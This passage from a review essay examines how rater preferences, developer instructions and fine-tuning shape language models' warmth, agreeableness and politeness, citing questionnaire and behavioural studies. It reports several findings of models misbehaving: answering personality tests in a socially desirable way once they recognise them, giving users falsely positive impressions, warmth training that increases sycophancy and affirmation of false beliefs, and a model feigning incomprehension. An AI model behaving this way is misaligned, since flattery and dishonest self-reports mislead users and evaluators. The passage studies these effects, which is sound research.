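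of the time. That is exactly the figure for friendliness in MultiPref, from raters with no taste for friendliness at all. *Feedback Forensics* can't rule this out, because it scores each trait separately and its results are correlations, as its developers say. Sharma and colleagues' regression does hold other features constant, but only the 23 that they chose.

The arena data also count somewhat against this version. If warmth generally accompanied quality, arena voters should have appeared to like warmth even if they were indifferent to warmth itself, but they hardly did. Either warmth and quality were less closely linked among the arena's models, or voters disliked warmth just enough to cancel the effect.

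A third possibility is that raters prefer friendly answers out of habit. Someone who has read friendly answers for a month may find a plain one curt, though they would not have on the first day. The preference would then be real, but its ultimate cause would be the developer's first prompt. The datasets don't record what each rater was used to, so they can't confirm or rule this out. They also provide little evidence about how raters judge truly rude answers, because when both models have learned to be civil, the less polite answer in a pair is usually only plainer rather than rude.

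### What a test of instructions would need

None of these studies gave comparable raters different instructions on tone, as in the split experiment described in the first section. That experiment would have to control several factors that are mixed together in the existing data.

The two answers in each pair should have the same facts, length and layout, and differ only in manner. For a question about a train's arrival time, comparing "17:15." with "You'll arrive at 17:15. Have a lovely trip!" would be a bad test, because the second answer is longer and most people favour longer answers. A fairer comparison for the second answer would be "You'll arrive at 17:15. That is local time." Some pairs should compare a plain answer with a rude one, and some should reply to an angry or upset user, where composure would show.

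Raters should be randomly assigned different instructions. One group might see only "helpful, truthful and harmless", another OpenAI's question about a customer assistant, and another Anthropic's request for politeness and friendliness. Using the developers' real wording would show the effect of those particular lines. Raters should also take a short quiz to confirm that they read the instructions, because some of Anthropic's raters ignored much more emphatic ones.

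A study could test the objection about habit by having half of each group first judge a long batch of warm answers and the other half a batch of plain ones, then giving everyone the same test pairs. If the first batch changes later choices, developers' starting prompts have been influencing raters as well as models.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. To tell a 55% choice rate from a 60% one, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about 1,530 independent judgements. But one person's judgements are not independent. If each rater makes 50 judgements and these correlate at 0.05, each group needs about 5,300 judgements, or 106 raters. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 raters in all, too few to run this test.

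## Trait scores of trained models set against their instructions

Raters' preferences affect users only if training passes them on, so researchers also measure the finished models. The most useful comparison is between a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and the chat-tuned version its developer made from it. Any difference in manner between the two arose after pretraining, but it could come from the guidelines, the raters' own taste, demonstrations or a prompt, because developers apply all of these after pretraining and rarely release the intermediate models.

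### Questionnaire scores before and after tuning

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports Big Five scores for base and tuned models. Tuned models typically scored about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness, one lower on neuroticism and one and a half higher on openness. If the base models' scores follow a bell curve, the average tuned model is more agreeable than about 69% of them, less neurotic than 84% and more open than 93%. The agreeableness result is the least certain. In a regression that predicts whether a model is tuned from its scores, each extra unit of agreeableness multiplies the odds that it is tuned by about 2.1, with a 95% interval from 1.03 (almost no effect) to 4.2.

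Taken at face value, these scores match the instructions poorly. Developers asked for politeness or friendliness much more often than for an even temper, yet agreeableness changed least. Only Anthropic, in Claude's character training, tried to train anything close to openness. Raters may have rewarded calm and curiosity without being asked to, but there are simpler explanations.

Neuroticism items ask about feelings, and DeepMind, Google and OpenAI all told their assistants or raters to avoid claims of human emotion. An assistant that has learned this will probably disagree with the item "Worry about things" and so score low on neuroticism, however it treats an angry user.

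Another is socially desirable answering, the tendency to pick the answer that makes a good impression. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, with a fresh session for each batch. A single question is hard to recognise as part of a personality test. With five, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the test more than 90% of the time. GPT-4's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, moved as follows:

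| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |

GPT-4 scored as much more agreeable and much calmer because the researchers changed the number of questions on the page. The change in agreeableness is more than twice the difference that *The Personality Illusion* found between base and tuned models, though the units may differ, since one is based on the spread among people and the other may be based on the spread among models. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test, its answers to single questions shifted about as much as they did with five questions at a time. Rewording every item in the negative roughly halved the bias, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't be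 the whole cause.

The bias also grew between Llama generations. Asking ten questions per prompt instead of one moved Llama 2's scores by 0.18 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. This is a problem for comparisons of base and tuned models, because a tuned model that is better at recognising a test could score as more agreeable without behaving differently in conversation. Salecha and colleagues left the effect of preference training on the bias to future research.

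Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured the bias by giving nine models the same questionnaire twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the size of the bias is

$$d_z = \frac{\text{average change in score}}{\text{standard deviation of the change}},$$

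with the sign set so that a positive number means a move towards the desirable end. Ordinary rating scales gave consistently large values. The researchers then built a version in which the model chooses between two statements about different traits that are almost equally flattering. A pair might set sympathising with others against finishing chores promptly. The two statements in a pair never differed by more than 0.18 on a nine-point scale of desirability. This format reduced the bias substantially and still recovered most of the intended personality profiles. The models were playing 50 invented people with known profiles, so the experiment is good evidence about the questionnaire format and says little about the personality of any assistant.

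Okada and colleagues find the bias unsurprising, since developers tune most models to be helpful and avoid offending. If they are right, a high agreeableness score reflects what models learned in tuning about which descriptions of a person sound good, which is different from being patient with a rude user. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites a study in which models avoided reporting less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly but expressed them in response to indirect prompts. *The Personality Illusion* also found a mismatch between models' self-reports and their behaviour.

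In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), Deas and McKeown had three small tuned models write messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly" or "vicious", then asked each model for its impression of the writer. When the question came from the user ("What is your impression of me?"), the models identified warm and cold writers correctly only 48 to 52% of the time, about as well as guessing, because they nearly always gave a positive answer. When the question was about the author of a text, Llama 3.1 8B got 81% right. A simple classifier could also tell warm writers from cold ones using the models' internal activity, so the models had the information but didn't report it to the user. Base versions did not necessarily lean towards the positive, and Deas and McKeown suggest that tuning may bring out the habit. Many people would call such answers polite, though OpenAI's current Model Spec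 might count them as white lies.

### Llama 3.1 measured by its behaviour

*MTI* (Jeong, 2026) scored ten small models on what they did in set situations, because questionnaires are unreliable. Nine of the models were tuned, and the tenth was the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which allows one comparison of a model before and after tuning.

| Measure | What it captures | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
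| Reactivity | How much answers change when only the wording or setting changes | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Compliance | Share of debates in which the model reverses its opinion under pressure | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Sociality | Increase in caring words when the request mentions emotional strain | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Resilience | Share of answer quality kept under overload, contradiction and false premises | 0.54 | 0.95 |

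Tuning made Llama steadier and more willing to give way, but left its sociality almost unchanged. Jeong suggests that pretraining may determine sociality, which would make it hard for developers to add later, but calls this a hypothesis because the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

The sociality result is surprising if raters' taste is the main source of warmth. MultiPref's raters chose the friendlier answer 71% of the time. Under the formula from the first section, with β at 0.2, that preference would take a model from being friendly in half its answers to being friendly in 99%. Either Meta's raters cared less about friendliness than MultiPref's, or training fell far short of the optimum, or the measure did not detect the change.

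The measure is probably at least partly at fault. A script counts words such as "feel", "support", "morale" and "care", divides the count by the length of the answer, and compares the results for a request that mentions an exhausted team and the same request without that mention. An assistant that is equally friendly in both cases scores zero. A friendly phrase such as "Have a lovely trip!" doesn't count, because it contains none of the listed words. The emotional request itself contains "team" and "morale", which are both on the list, so a model can raise its score by repeating the user's words. No human rater checked the scoring.

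Sociality also varied far more among the tuned models than between the two versions of Llama. The tuned models ranged from 0.13 for Hugging Face's SmolLM2 to 0.38 for Alibaba's Qwen3. Google's two Gemma models, of different sizes and generations, scored 0.33 and 0.34. Developers evidently differ in something that affects the score, but without the base versions of the other models it's impossible to tell whether the difference is in their pretraining text or their tuning.

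Resilience mostly measures competence, though the name suggests composure. On tasks with too much information, the base model kept 17% of its quality and the tuned one kept 94%. On questions with a false premise, the base model did slightly better because it barely engaged with the questions. The test comes closest to provocation in the compliance debates, where the last of five messages tells the model that it doesn't seem to understand the topic well enough to have an opinion. Even there, the script records only whether the model changed its mind, not whether it stayed civil.

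The base model's perfect record in those debates may not reflect firmness either, because the script searches for phrases that state a position, and a base model often continues a text instead of taking a side. Tuning doesn't always produce a model that gives in. Of the nine tuned models, three never changed their opinion and one always did.

### More distance than people use

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) also compares models' politeness with people's. In each scene, someone asks for an opinion on a performance, such as a presentation, that the speaker privately rates from zero to three hearts. The speaker wants to be accurate, to make the person feel good, or both. A fourth version of each scene gives no goal, which shows what a model does by default.

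In the first experiment, models chose from eight replies, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". The table gives correlations for four models before and after tuning. The last two columns show how closely a model's default choices resembled its choices when it had an explicit goal.

| Model | Match with people's choices | Default resembles kindness | Default resembles accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
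| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.17 | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.86 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.75 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.19 → 0.10 | 0.83 → 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.55 |

Tuning brought every model's choices a little closer to people's but didn't make the models kinder by default. Resemblance to kindness fell in three of the four models, and the exception, Llama 3.1 8B, could hardly do the task. Model size affected how well choices matched people's much more than tuning did. Eight short replies leave little room for warmth, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that tuning instils it.

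In the second experiment, 156 people and three tuned models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own replies. Zhao and Hawkins sorted the wording using the categories of the linguists Brown and Levinson, who distinguish positive politeness, such as compliments and shows of interest, from negative politeness, which keeps a respectful distance through hedges and indirect wording. People hedged less the more they liked the performance. The models kept hedging even when the assessment was good, which could make sincere praise sound doubtful.

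Models that had only copied how raters write would not show this pattern. But training on comparisons teaches a model what raters like to read, which may differ from what they would write. Another 156 people compared the human and model replies and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. The margin was largest when the speaker was supposed to be accurate and smallest when there was no stated goal. People thus tended to prefer the models' replies even though these differed from what people write, which fits the view that training follows readers' preferences.

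That view doesn't easily explain the distancing. The preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in their politeness strategies, so these readers don't seem to have rewarded the extra hedging. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that training to reduce harm led models to avoid imposing. Instructions could have had a similar effect, as Ouyang and colleagues suspected they did on InstructGPT's hedging.

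The readers may also have had a preference too small for the experiment to detect. With 624 comparisons between a human and a model reply, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a 52% preference would be indistinguishable from chance. By the formula, even a preference that small could strengthen a habit. Zhao and Hawkins say they can't explain what the readers liked, and guess that many ignored the speaker's goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

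### Warmth installed on purpose

In some experiments, researchers choose a trait, train a model to have it and measure the result. These experiments show that written instructions can give a model a particular manner, but not how a deployed assistant acquired its manner, since it may also have learned from raters' comparisons and users' feedback.

*More Than Just Style* (2026) describes models steered towards the "Feeling" or "Thinking" preference from Myers-Briggs personality tests. One model initially chose the Feeling answer on 63% of questions. Training towards Feeling raised this to 83%, and training towards Thinking lowered it to 39%. Prompting had a stronger effect, moving the figure to 93% for Feeling and 9% for Thinking, so a deployed assistant's score could depend as much on its system prompt as on its raters.

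*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on warmth, from the fine-tuning experiment described in the first section. GPT-4o had rewritten the training answers under explicit instructions to keep their meaning and factual accuracy. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models sounded warmer. The researchers then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals', in percentage points.

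| User's message | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| With admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness didn't change the gap significantly. The figures come from separate regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract is well above the 7.4-point average and presumably describes the worse cases. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief.

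Several controls point to warmth as the cause of the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm texts may differ in more than warmth, but the evidence that warmth caused the errors is strong.

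The result also complicates the distinction between specified and emergent traits. The researchers asked for warmth and accuracy, but the training increased sycophancy as well as warmth, even though no rater compared answers during it. An assistant can therefore become more sycophantic without any new reward for flattery. OpenAI had asked for a warm, empathetic default style two months before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so some of that model's flattery may have come from the specified warmth as well as from users' thumbs-up ratings.

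Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, so a model may learn the two habits together from their text. Or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, and the fine-tuning may have strengthened that preference. All five models were already tuned for chat, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Repeating it on base models would help, because the effect should be smaller there if the second explanation is right.

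### Warm replies to disagreeable users

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked for a way to train warmth without making a model too compliant. "Low-agreeableness" in the title describes the users in their training data. GPT-4o rewrote users' messages to be sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, and rewrote the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. Cheung and Yang thus specified both warmth and composure through examples, much as LAION told its volunteers to stay polite to rude users.

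They used nearly the same friend-or-stranger measure of warmth as Ibrahim and colleagues. Higher scores mean warmer text.

| Model | Before training | Warm replies, ordinary users | Unchanged replies, disagreeable users | Warm replies, disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.053 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
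| SmolLM3 3B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

With both sides rewritten, all four models were warmer and complied with fewer harmful requests than before training, though two gained less warmth than they did from warm replies alone. The evidence for an improvement over ordinary warmth training is weaker. On direct harmful requests, only Llama's improvement was statistically significant after correction for testing four models, and the researchers had used Llama to pick low agreeableness from ten candidate personality profiles.

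In a separate test on existing conversations, training on a common empathy dataset raised Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 75%, while training on conversations with disagreeable users lowered it to 36%. Friendly training data can therefore teach a model to go along with people, and how much it does so depends partly on how the users in that data behave. The researchers increased the kindness aspect of agreeableness while reducing a harmful form of cooperation.

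Cheung and Yang's prompts ask for dangerous help and don't insult the model, so they don't test composure itself. Their main safety test counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of about 30 stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which might favour a model that has learned to apologise. In one example, a user asks for the best way to torture someone. The trained model apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means and offers to help if they can explain. It stays courteous by claiming not to understand, as Anthropic's 2022 assistant did when asked why liberals are so stupid.
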